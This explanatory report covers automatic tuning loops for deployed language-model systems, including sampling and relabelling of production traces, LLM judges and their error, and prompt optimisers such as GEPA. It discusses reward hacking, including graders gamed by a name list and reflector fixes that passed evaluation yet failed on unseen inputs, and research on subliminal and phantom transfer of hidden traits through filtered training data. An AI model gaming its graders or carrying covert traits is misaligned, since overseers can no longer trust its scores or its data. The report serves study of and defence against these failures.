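# Automatic Tuning of Deployed Language-Model Systems on Production Data, With and Without Human Review

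## What is tuned, and how does the loop run?

Automatic tuning of a deployed language-model system means letting software adjust a product already in use, based on how it has handled users' requests. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, and companies build support assistants, search tools and coding aids on these models. Engineers have mostly adjusted these products by hand. When a customer complained, a developer would read the conversation, reword the instructions and try a handful of cases. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI now publish tools that automate much of this work.

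The model is one part of the product. OpenAI's developer tutorial *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* calls the rest the "harness": the instructions, the tools the model may call, the routing rules, the required output format and the checks on the output. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also includes memories in the harness, along with skills, which are written procedures that the model consults for certain kinds of task. The harness shapes what the system does without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

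Configuration means everything about the deployed system that its operator can change: prompts (the standing text instructions), worked examples, the choice of model, sampling settings (which control how random the choice of words is), tools, routing rules and, in some loops, the weights. *AgentCore optimization*, the documentation for an Amazon Web Services tuning service, describes a "configuration bundle", a numbered, read-only snapshot of prompts, model names and tool descriptions. An operator can switch bundles without releasing new code, so changes are easy to make and undo.

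NVInfo, an internal assistant that serves NVIDIA's more than 30,000 employees, shows how much depends on the parts around the model. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how a router, itself a language model, sends each question to one of seven specialised sections, including holidays, company policies and cafeteria menus. Other components then reword the question, search for documents, rank them, write the answer and add citations. When an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada gives, the router picked the section on public holidays instead of the one on policies. The employee got no answer, and improving the component that writes answers would not have helped.

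### Why a fixed configuration falls behind

A deployed system can get worse even if nobody changes its configuration, because the conditions around it change. *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (LithosAI, 2026) lists some causes: model providers release new families every month, the tools a system calls change their interfaces, and users start asking for different things. AWS's *Introducing the agent performance loop* adds that teams reuse prompts in settings they weren't written for. Drift is the general term for such change over time, whether in the requests, the system's behaviour, the standard of quality or the model that scores the answers.

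Both companies offer a remedy, and neither supports its account with measurements of an untouched system losing quality over time. Part of the mechanism is still plausible. Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* reports that prompts often did not carry over cleanly from one model to another, so changing the model, or even slightly editing the wording, risked breaking cases that had worked. An operator whose supplier withdraws a model faces this risk even if nothing was wrong with the old configuration. A system can also become outdated without losing quality if a cheaper model comes out that would do the job as well.

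A fixed configuration also repeats its mistakes. In the Hindustan Times, Mukesh Bansal, founder of the vendor NuPlay AI, described a retailer's assistant that mistakes a damaged-item claim for a change of mind and applies the wrong refund rule. An employee corrects the case, but weeks later the assistant makes the same mistake with another customer because the correction was never used to update it.

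The tuning loop needs evidence from outside the model, and an operator's most plentiful source is its own traffic. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite expert instructions, called skills, with no task, run or score to guide them. Every model did worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark. On one of them, SkillsBench, scores fell by 15 points on average after thirty rounds. The rewriting moved each text closer to what the model would have written from the topic alone, and expert knowledge outside that range was lost first. A retailer might lose its unusual rules this way, such as a longer return period for mattresses, which no model could guess.

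### One request through the cycle

Take an invented retailer whose refund-support assistant answers 100,000 requests a day. Its configuration consists of a prompt that contains the refund policy, a few worked examples, a mid-priced model and three tools: one looks up an order, one issues a refund, and one hands the conversation to a member of staff. The tuning cycle runs as follows:

log → sample → relabel → search → evaluate offline → release to some users → measure → keep or roll back → log again

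A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked base and that she no longer wants it. The assistant classifies this as a change of mind and offers a refund minus the return postage. When she writes again, a staff member takes over and refunds her in full.

The system logs all of this as a production trace, which stores the input, context, tool calls and output of one real request, along with what the user did next. Shukla and colleagues report, for example, that NVInfo's records include the question and any rewording of it, the section the router chose, the retrieved documents, the prompts, how long components took and the result of the safety checks, and that a data pipeline joins these to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Company policy restricted the storage of complete question-and-answer pairs, so the log had gaps.

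Re-examining 100,000 traces a day is impractical, so the software draws a sample of, say, 1,000, chosen to suit the owner's aim. In LithosAI's system, the owner samples recent failures to fix bugs, samples broad recent traffic to make general improvements, or reruns an older set if they suspect something has broken. The kettle trace is included in the sample because the customer wrote twice.

The next step is relabelling, in which a person or a stronger model gives a sampled trace a new correct answer, score or critique. The kettle's new label is "damaged on arrival, full refund, no postage". Much of the scoring in these loops is done by a judge, a language model that scores outputs against written criteria, and people then have to check the judge. Dropbox's *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* describes how engineers adjusted the judges until their scores better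 matched a small set of human labels, then used the judges' scores to improve a chat assistant's prompt. The e-commerce company Shopify treats the rate at which human experts agree with one another as the ceiling for its judge.

A judge can be very inaccurate. At NVIDIA, one flagged 140 questions as misrouted, but only 32 were. Shukla and colleagues also report that it detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

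The optimiser, which is software and often itself a language model, then proposes new configurations and selects among them. In Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*, a separate model called the "reflector" reads the traces of failed cases, identifies why they failed and proposes specific edits. Microsoft found that a stronger reflector improved results more than any other single change, including a better model for the assistant itself. For the retailer, the optimiser proposes adding a line to the prompt that tells the assistant to apply the damaged-goods policy whenever a customer reports damage on arrival, whatever else the message contains.

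Before any customer sees the new line, the software scores the candidate on stored examples. This step, called offline evaluation, matters because fixing one behaviour often breaks another. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that approves business travel. The assistant approved a $4,800 trip without calling its budget-checking tool or getting the required sign-off. A new rule about cost thresholds fixed that case but broke the exception for emergency travel, which began to escalate everything. The retailer guards against a related error by showing the optimiser only 800 of its 1,000 relabelled traces. The other 200, called the held-out set, are used only to check the optimiser's result.

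A new version can be released gradually. In dogfooding, staff use the candidate in their own work before or alongside customers. A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version first and allows rollback, a return to the previous version. Pydantic, which makes developer tools, suggests starting with 5% of traffic when changing models, which for the retailer would be 5,000 requests a day. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares measured outcomes. Not every loop includes gradual release. When Microsoft described its optimiser, an approved candidate replaced the running version all at once, and gradual release was still in development.

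After a few days the retailer compares how often customers in each group wrote again, how often staff overrode the assistant, and how much money was paid out. The new version does better and becomes the default. As AWS points out, the winner's traces are then the input for the next cycle, so from the second round onwards the loop learns from behaviour it produced itself. A gate is any check that a candidate must pass before it becomes the default, and it can be either a person's approval or a score threshold.

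### Depth and speed

The line about damaged goods is a change to a prompt. Changes to prompts and settings are the shallowest kind and the easiest to inspect, because a manager who has never programmed can read the new sentence and object to it.

An optimiser can also change the code and tools around the prompts. LithosAI let its optimiser do this for an agent, a system that works through a task in several steps and calls tools along the way. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line engineering tasks, new file-search tools, a verification step and similar edits raised the pass rate from 64% to 77.5% with the same model. Giving the easier tasks to a cheaper model then raised it to 80.1%, at a cost of $0.53 a task compared with $1.31 at the start. On SWE-Bench Verified, where the tasks are real software faults to repair, editing prompts or tools alone gained nothing, and the improvement came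 from combining models. These figures should be discounted because LithosAI reports scores on the same tasks the optimiser searched on and mentions no held-out set. The tasks also come from public benchmarks with automatic tests, whereas a production system would have live traffic and a judge.

The deepest change is to the model's weights, through further training, or fine-tuning. NVIDIA wanted to replace its router, a model with 70 billion parameters, with one that had 8 billion. Shukla and colleagues found that the small model chose the right section 14% of the time without changes, 86% with a better prompt and 96% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model matched the large model's accuracy and took less than a third of the time. The test set had only about 270 questions, so a difference of a point or two would mean little. Reviewers cannot read a change in weights as they would read a sentence,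 so they can examine only the training data and how the system behaves afterwards.

The speed of these loops varies just as widely. NVIDIA's team worked from three months of complaints. The invented retailer runs its loop every day, which fits AWS's complaint that central teams work in weekly or monthly cycles while agents drift daily. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, has the fastest loop and makes the deepest kind of change, using its users' interactions to produce a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) every five hours.

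At the retailer's volume, the system would give about nine million answers between versions on a quarterly cycle, 100,000 on a daily cycle and 21,000 on a five-hour cycle. A fast loop can therefore replace a bad version before it does much harm. But if a person had to approve each release, a five-hour cycle would require approvals four or five times a day, including at night.

### Goodhart's law

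A loop can only optimise what it can measure. The retailer wants to treat customers correctly under its policy, but its software measures a proxy, a score that stands in for that aim, such as the share of customers who do not write again within a day. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. This is partly due to luck. Suppose that twenty candidates are equally good and that each one's score carries a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest scorer will on average score about 1.9 points above its true worth, so picking it will look like progress. A held-out set exposes that error, because the luck does not carry over to fresh examples, but it does not help where the proxy itself differs from the goal. An assistant that grants every claim would get few second messages,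 as would one so tiresome that customers give up, and both would score just as well on new customers. Raising the score by a route that its designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

Graders used in practice can be gamed. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial on summarizing pharmaceutical documents, uses four. One gives full marks to any summary within 20% of a hundred words, and another counts how many of the chemical names in the source reappear exactly. A hundred-word list of those names could satisfy both. The tutorial adds a measure of textual similarity and a judge to catch what the simple checks miss, so the grading depends heavily on the judge. Microsoft says it keeps a developer in the loop because its reflector has proposed fixes that passed the evaluation but caused failures on inputs the evaluation did not contain.

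### Where a person decides

The label "self-improving" does not reliably show how much of the cycle runs without people. Shukla and colleagues apply it to a system whose staff went through 250 complaints by hand to find ten faulty rewordings. LithosAI calls its optimiser "fully autonomous", yet a person chooses which version goes live. In OpenAI's tutorial, by contrast, a new prompt replaces the old one once its score passes a threshold, and the loop alerts engineers if it runs out of attempts. These systems are not necessarily self-improving in the stronger sense used in debates about AI's future. Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement, in which a system's gains make it better at producing further gains.

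The retailer could involve a person at almost any step of its loop. Someone could choose which traces to sample, decide what the kettle's owner should have received, write the judge's criteria, or approve the new line in the prompt or have it withdrawn. OpenAI lets the developer choose how much to automate, from having a person approve changes to merging and deploying them automatically, and suggests that developers can automate more as they come to trust the automatic checks. The central question is which of these steps a person decides, and what changes if nobody does.

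## How are production requests sampled and relabelled?

The refund retailer can relabel about 1,000 of its 100,000 daily requests, so the sampling rule determines which mistakes the loop can learn from. Operators mostly sample traces at random or select those that users complained about or a judge scored badly.

Random sampling gives every request the same chance of selection, so it is the only one of these rules that gives a fair estimate of how well the system does overall. It is poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one request in a thousand, 100 of the retailer's customers encounter it every day, but a daily random sample of 1,000 requests contains one case on average and none on 37% of days. Labellers also spend most of their effort on answers that were fine.

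Complaints identify answers that upset users, but not failures that users don't notice. Shopify had this problem with a tool that turns a merchant's plain-English description of a group of customers into a database query. When a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, the tool wrote a query that found nobody. It should have refused, because Shopify holds no data on occupation, but the merchant would conclude that no doctors shopped there. Complaints are also one-sided. Customers write in about refunds they didn't get, but hardly anyone reports a refund that was too generous, so tuning only on complaints would push the retailer's assistant towards granting refunds.

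A judge can score far more traffic than people could read, and it can pick out the worst of that traffic, including failures that no user reported. But it misses every bad answer that it rates highly.

All of these rules depend on what the log contains. Shopify's training examples for the customer-search tool were tens of thousands of production queries that had already passed evaluation. They included no refusals, so no way of sampling them would have taught the model to refuse.

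Operators can combine sampling rules. In *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht describes the small set of inputs on which Airbnb tests each release candidate. Her team samples in proportion to traffic, then adds extra examples of rare languages and input types, along with cases from past incidents. This mix finds more faults per label, but the operator has to reweight the results to match real traffic before reporting an overall success rate.

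### Complaints at NVIDIA

Complaints can provide very little material, as NVInfo shows. Shukla and colleagues report that its 800 users ask about 2,000 distinct questions a week. In three months, or about 26,000 questions at that rate, the team collected 1,224 ratings, 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down. Users therefore rated roughly one answer in twenty and complained about one in fifty. The team acknowledges that so few ratings make the sample biased. It also says that people are more likely to report bad answers than good ones, although it collected more thumbs-up than thumbs-down.

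The 495 complaints broke down as follows:

- 26 (5.25%) were routing errors, where the question went to the wrong specialised section.
- About 16 (3.2%) were rewording errors, a figure the team extrapolated from 250 complaints. In one, the system expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team" when RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services.
- 453 (91.5%) were "other".

NVIDIA then improved the two components it could identify as sources of error, which together accounted for less than a tenth of the complaints. Shukla and colleagues conclude that the steps that find documents, rank them and write the answer need more work.

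| Component | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 96% | 96% | 0.26 s | 0.08 s |
| Rewording | 73.8% | 77.5% | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

The speed gains are real but small for the user, about one second off a response that took roughly twelve. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the test probably included few of the old router's mistakes. The router's data consisted of 729 original questions and 32 corrected mistakes, minus duplicates, and the team held back 40% of it for testing. If the corrections were spread evenly, the old router had got about 13 of the 274 test questions wrong. A new router could fail all 13 and still score 95% by getting the rest right. The vacation-days question now reaches the right section, but the overall score would be much the same even if the other errors remained.

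For rewording, the team chose four of the ten faulty examples it had found and had a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, generate 5,000 similar ones. It trained on 80% of these and tested on 10%, so it measured the 3.7-point gain on about 500 artificial questions. On a test that size, two equally good models could differ by about that much by chance, unless they mostly failed on the same questions. The new model also had an advantage because it, unlike the old one, had trained on questions from the same generator. Shukla and colleagues do not report whether employees complained less afterwards.

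### Shopify's loop

Shopify starts with a definition of quality rather than with complaints. Its GraphQL agent answers merchants' questions about their stores, such as which products are almost out of stock. The agent writes a query, runs it and puts the result into plain language. It handles up to 2,000 requests a minute.

The product team first writes a rubric that defines each score for four criteria (completeness, execution, response quality and safety). The two best annotators then independently score the same 25 randomly chosen conversations. If they disagree badly, the team assumes the rubric is ambiguous and rewrites it, reasoning that wording that confuses people who work on the product every day will also confuse a model.

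Shopify measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two annotators mark the same 25 answers as pass or fail. One passes 15, the other passes 16, and they agree on 20, so observed agreement is 0.80. If they had marked at random at those rates, both would pass an answer 0.60 × 0.64 = 38.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.40 × 0.36 = 14.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.528. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528), or about 0.58.

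A kappa of 0.58 from 25 samples is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.17 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.25 to 0.9. Shopify treats a kappa of around 0.2 as a sign of an ambiguous rubric and one above 0.75 as substantial agreement, and this result hardly distinguishes between the two. Twenty-five samples are enough to catch a very poor rubric but too few to set the ceiling for a judge, which is Shopify's other use of the figure. Even 100 samples would leave an interval from about 0.4 to 0.75.

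The rubric becomes the judge's first prompt. Two prompt optimisers, GEPA and ACE, then revise it to bring the judge's scores closer to the human ones. The optimisers need the reasons behind the human scores, so Shopify asks annotators to explain every score in detail. Evaluators of Dropbox's chat assistant also explain their scores, which cover five dimensions of each conversation, and attach failure codes such as "stale evidence" or "missing context". Dropbox samples these conversations from its own employees' chats, so it is unclear how well the judge would do on requests that only outside customers make.

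Shopify wants a better product, so it checks the judge against more than human scores. It also backtests the judge on old A/B tests, in which real users had already shown which version did better, to see whether the judge scores the winner higher. This check is stronger with more tests, but Shopify doesn't say how many it used. With only three, a judge that picked at random would match every result one time in eight. The old tests also compared versions that nobody had tuned against this judge, so they can't show how well it evaluates answers selected for their high scores from it.

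Engineers also check the judges by deliberately making one behaviour worse, offline or on a small share of traffic, and seeing whether the right score falls. For example, if the agent stops trying to meet the merchant's goal, the goal-fulfilment score should drop while the others hold steady. Shopify keeps each judge small so that the results are easy to interpret, but these tests can only cover faults that someone has thought of.

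The team next improves the prompts, tools and code around a bought-in frontier model. Once those gains run out, the loop turns to the weights of a smaller model, and from here most of it runs automatically:

1. The software searches anonymised traffic for conversations that the judge scored low.
2. A panel of frontier reasoning models criticises each failure, and an "arbiter" merges the criticisms into one repair instruction.
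3. The software inserts that instruction before the user's turn and replays the conversation from there.
4. The judge scores the replay. If it passes, it becomes training material.
5. If it fails, annotators from the data company Toloka correct the conversation by hand, using the same rubric.

This repair process runs daily. Each day Shopify also fine-tunes all the smaller model's weights on all the data collected so far, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier. Shopify then trains the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

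Shopify estimates that serving this traffic could cost $27 million a year with a frontier model and about $1 million with the smaller model, a saving of 96%. These projections are based on average token costs. Shopify gives no cost for the panel, the annotators or the daily training. It also says the smaller model's quality exceeds the frontier model's, but it doesn't publish scores.

The judge picks the failures, approves the repairs, supplies the reward in training and measures the result. The annotators see only the repairs that the judge rejected, so if it wrongly approves one, the bad answer enters the training data without human review. The only data that don't depend on the judge are the random sample that people labelled and, if Shopify repeats the backtest, the behaviour of real users.

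### When the judge is wrong

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how a judge's mistakes distort a quality score. Let θ be the true share of good answers, *s* the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *f* the share of bad answers that it passes. The judge will then report a pass rate of

θ × *s* + (1 − θ) × *f*

If 77.8% of the retailer's answers are good, and its judge passes 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the judge passes 0.739 + 0.111 = 85% of all answers. With these error rates, the pass rate is too high for any system whose true share of good answers is below about 91%.

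Tuning can change this error. If the error stayed constant, the retailer could still tell whether a new version was better than the old one. But an optimiser keeps whatever the judge passes, and it can get more passes by making bad answers look better, for example by citing a policy paragraph that doesn't apply. If the judge now passes 60% of bad answers, the reported score rises two points to about 87%, although customers get only as many good answers as before.

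Lee and colleagues recommend a correction. The operator has people label some answers, estimates the judge's two error rates from them, and solves the formula for θ:

θ = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the retailer's original system, this gives (0.85 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 77.8%, which is correct. Using old error rates on a new version is risky.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
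| True quality | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Share of bad answers the judge passes | 50% | 60% |
| Judge's report | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| Report corrected with the original error rates | 77.8% | 82.7% |

The correction has increased the false gain from two points to five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing one calibration across models by default, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover error can make the worse one look better. Under this advice, a loop that releases a new version every day would need fresh human labels every day.

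It would also need many of them. With 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled by people, Lee and colleagues' formula would estimate the retailer's true quality only to within about nine points either way, however many answers the judge scores. They propose choosing the mix of good and bad examples after a small pilot, which narrows the interval for the same number of labels, but it would still be far too wide to detect a two-point change.

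The same judge also limits which failures the loop can collect for relabelling. Of 1,000 answers, 222 are bad. The judge flags 111 of these, along with 39 good answers, and passes the other 111 bad ones, so half the retailer's failures never reach the relabelling step. When *f* rises to 60%, the judge passes 133 bad answers, and fewer failures reach relabelling just as the loop reports progress.

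Labels vary even when the system hasn't changed. Saberidokht reports that at Airbnb, about three-quarters of model-written reference answers come out differently when the team reruns the labelling on identical inputs, though many of the new references may be equally good. The same judge's score on the same data also varies by about 1%, while the improvements Airbnb is looking for are only 1% to 3%. Her team now stores every reference and score and reuses them when the input is the same. This removes the variation between runs. It also saves a lot of work, because more than half of the outputs from competing versions turned out to be identical. It doesn't make the labels more accurate, because wrong answers are stored and reused too.

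### Dropping the examples on which judges disagree

An operator can ask several judges to try to cancel out one judge's mistakes, as Shopify did for the customer-search tool that could not refuse requests. Toloka's annotators supplied about 600 ordinary queries and 602 requests that the tool should have refused. When Shopify simply added these to its production examples, near-identical requests had opposite labels, and the model improved little.

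Shopify then showed four frontier models some of the human-labelled cases and had them judge the whole training collection. A label changed only if all four agreed on both the verdict and the reasoning. Otherwise the loop discarded the example. Each judge matched the human labels nearly 90% of the time, with a kappa above 0.75. The tool's evaluation score rose from 0.619 to 0.798, but Shopify points out that the original model was trained without any refusals, so any refusal data would have helped. The fairer comparison is with a model trained on the simple merger, which scored 0.762. The final model refused correctly in 86.3% of cases and wrongly refused 4.6% of legitimate requests.

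A unanimity rule discards many examples. If four judges were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, all four would be right on 66% of the examples. The rule would discard 34%, and nearly all the rest would be correct. Shopify doesn't say how much it discarded, only that the judges disagreed "often".

The discarded examples are the vague requests, the odd phrasings and the cases near the line between "possible" and "impossible", which are also the cases where the tool most needs guidance. A model trained on the remainder gets clean labels for easy requests but does not learn to handle hard ones. If the operator filters its held-out set in the same way, testing will not reveal the gap. Shopify accepts this loss of coverage to keep its labels clean. It says that a person should review disputed examples, yet the running loop it describes drops them. The newer loop for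 the GraphQL agent handles this better because it sends conversations that the panel cannot repair to an annotator.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, because frontier models learn from overlapping data and can share a misconception. Suppose that 5% of requests mislead all four judges at once and that the rest of their mistakes are independent, so that each judge is still right 90% of the time overall. Requiring unanimity then keeps about 82% of the examples, but 6% of those have a wrong label, which a fifth judge misled by the same requests wouldn't catch.

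### Errors and favouritism in relabelled data

The tuned system may learn the relabelling model's mistakes. For example, if the retailer's relabeller applies the usual 30-day return period to mattresses, which have a longer one, it will replace every correct answer about mattress returns with a wrong one. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but a consistent error like this is worse because the optimiser treats it as a rule. Human errors spread in the same way. Shopify warns that its judges inherit any bias or error in the small human-labelled set that the team used to calibrate them.

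A relabelling model also leaves its style in the answers it writes, and a related judge may reward that style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts and another on Gemini 1.5's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the copies against one another. Each copy's win rate under its own teacher was compared with its average win rate under both judges, and the teachers favoured their own copies by 23.6%. This is about the result for a copy that wins 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other judge, because 62% is 24% higher than the average of 50%.

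The favour shrank as the relationship between the model that wrote the training answers and the judge grew more distant:

| Relation between the writer of the answers and the judge | Favour |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models of the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The effect also depended on the pair, and was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Rewriting the answers to remove either their style or their formatting roughly halved the effect for GPT and Gemini, while changing the wording reduced it less. The judges were about as accurate as random guessing at identifying their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text does not guard against the bias. Instructing the judge to be fair didn't help either, but adjusting its scores with a separate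 set of examples cut a related measure of bias, based on human labels, from 17.8 to 7.3.

The judge's bias also depends on how the operator uses the relabelled answers. The 23.6% figure came from fine-tuning on whole answers. When the small model learned only from a teacher's choice between two answers, the bias was 5.2%, and when it only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt, there was none. A retailer that tunes prompts therefore faces much less risk of this bias than one that retrains weights. A retailer that does retrain can use a judge from a different company than its relabeller, which costs little. Shopify does not name the models behind its panel or its judge, so outsiders can't tell whether this bias could affect its claim to beat the frontier model.

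### Hidden traits

Relabelled data can also carry traits that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student", a copy of the same base model without the instruction, on the remaining lists and ask it in fifty different ways to name its favourite animal.

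In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran this with 25,800 number lists and a seven-billion-parameter model. The student named the cat 3% of the time after all its weights were retrained, and 87% of the time after training only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the weights. The 87% figure is close to a worst case, because for each set-up Feng and colleagues reported the result at the learning rate that produced the strongest effect.

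Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it appeared only with adapters of certain sizes, vanished when they retrained all the weights, and depended heavily on the prompt. One student model named the wolf 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training but 13% without one, against 9% for the untrained model. Feng and colleagues reply that Nief and colleagues used a single learning rate for every adapter size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters transmitted the trait most strongly, and with 500,000 lists full retraining transmitted it too. Their evidence on this point is better because it explains both teams' results. The finding about prompts still stands, but operators commonly train and run a product under the same system prompt, so it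 gives them little reassurance. Adapters are also a popular way to fine-tune and take less compute than full retraining. NVIDIA used one for NVInfo, and Airbnb trains small ones to fix individual bugs, though on far fewer examples than these experiments needed.

The main protection is a difference in base model. Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student had to share a base model for a trait to transfer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two separately developed models. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that traits can sometimes transfer without a shared base model. They used very small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. When teacher and student were the same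 model, 97% of training runs picked up the trait more strongly than any control run, and in those runs the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in starting weights, data order, size or design, 14% to 47% of runs exceeded every control run, with typical rises of 1 to 6 points.

A loop meets the shared-base condition when a model relabels for a copy of itself, for example if the retailer fine-tunes its assistant on answers that the same model wrote with a longer prompt. Skills can transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters in the best version, while one trained on the ordinary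 model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A student with a different base model did not improve. Repeated retraining does not reliably remove a trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a preference for owls was still present after ten generations, each a fresh copy of the base model trained only on the previous generation's filtered numbers.

A relabeller can pass on a preference without writing anything. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write number lists and used a cat-loving judge only to choose between them. Training on those choices raised the student's preference for cats, and training on the reversed choices lowered it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to Shopify's set-up by using a judge's scores as the reward in GRPO. They found transfer in 17 of 48 combinations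 of model, judge, task and animals. The shifts were small, and in several of the 17 the animal the student named did not measurably change. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family. Their judge scored text by how probable it found the text. A judge that scores against a written rubric, as Shopify's does, may leave less room for such a signal.

Ordinary prose is less safe than numbers in one respect, because it can carry a bias from one model family to another. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a hidden liking for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and researchers remove every answer that mentions the country. Students from other model families still acquire the liking. Two analyses from 2026, one by Conmy and one by Casademunt and colleagues, attribute this to faint traces of meaning left in the text, and Feng and colleagues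 report results consistent with that view. Filters built on language models missed many of those traces even when given the topic to look for, but *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that a much simpler tool, which compares the average meaning of the texts with that of a clean set, could identify the topic without being given it.

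## How is a better configuration found?

The retailer's optimiser uses 800 relabelled traces to find a better prompt, model or setting. It can't try every option, because a prompt can be worded in endless ways and every trial costs money. Scoring one candidate on all 800 traces means running the assistant 800 times and paying for a judge to read each answer. Optimisers therefore propose a change, score it on a limited number of examples, keep it if the score improves, and repeat.

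Dropbox runs this search with DSPy, a programming toolkit that *DSPy* (2023) presented as an alternative to long prompts written by trial and error. The developer declares what each step of a program takes in and returns, and a compiler writes the prompt. The retailer could declare a step that takes a customer's message and an order record and returns a refund decision. If it later changes models, it can rerun the compiler without changing the program.

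MIPROv2, one of several optimisers in DSPy, writes candidate instructions, gathers sets of worked examples, and uses the scores of pairings it has already tried to choose the next one. The reason a pairing did badly can't be determined from its score. On its heaviest setting, MIPROv2 starts with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, which makes 324 possible pairings for a one-step program.

### GEPA

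GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, has a language model read what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set out the algorithm:

1. The operator splits the examples into a feedback set and a validation set. GEPA scores the starting prompt on the whole validation set.
2. GEPA picks one of the prompts it has found so far and runs it on a few examples from the feedback set (three, in the experiments).
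3. A language model reads the traces, the scores and any written comments from the evaluator, such as an error message, and rewrites the prompt. If the system has several prompts, GEPA takes them in turn.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few examples and drops it if the score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
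6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

In step 2, GEPA doesn't simply pick the best prompt so far. Suppose the retailer has three prompts and four validation examples, with 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one:

| Prompt | Cracked kettle | Late mattress return | Missing parcel | Unwanted gift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
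| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Prompt B is the only one that gets the mattress right, but it has the worst average. A search that always developed the prompt with the best average would never build on B's mattress rule. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one example, then removes any prompt that another one matches or beats on every example. This removes C, because A does at least as well on all four examples, and leaves A and B as the Pareto frontier. GEPA chooses between them at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each has the top score, so it develops A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4.

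Agrawal and colleagues compared these ways of choosing on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Always developing the best configuration so far raised the average score by 6.1 points, keeping a short list of the best ones raised it by 5.1, and choosing from the Pareto frontier raised it by 12.4.

They also compared GEPA with other methods on six tasks, which included maths, multi-step searches of Wikipedia and following precise instructions. The average scores were:

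| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO ran the system 24,000 times on each task, while GEPA ran it between about 1,800 and 7,100 times. GEPA used most of those runs to score candidates rather than to learn from failures. All the GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total. GRPO did better on one task, the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, where it scored 38% to GEPA's 32%. That exam has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems.

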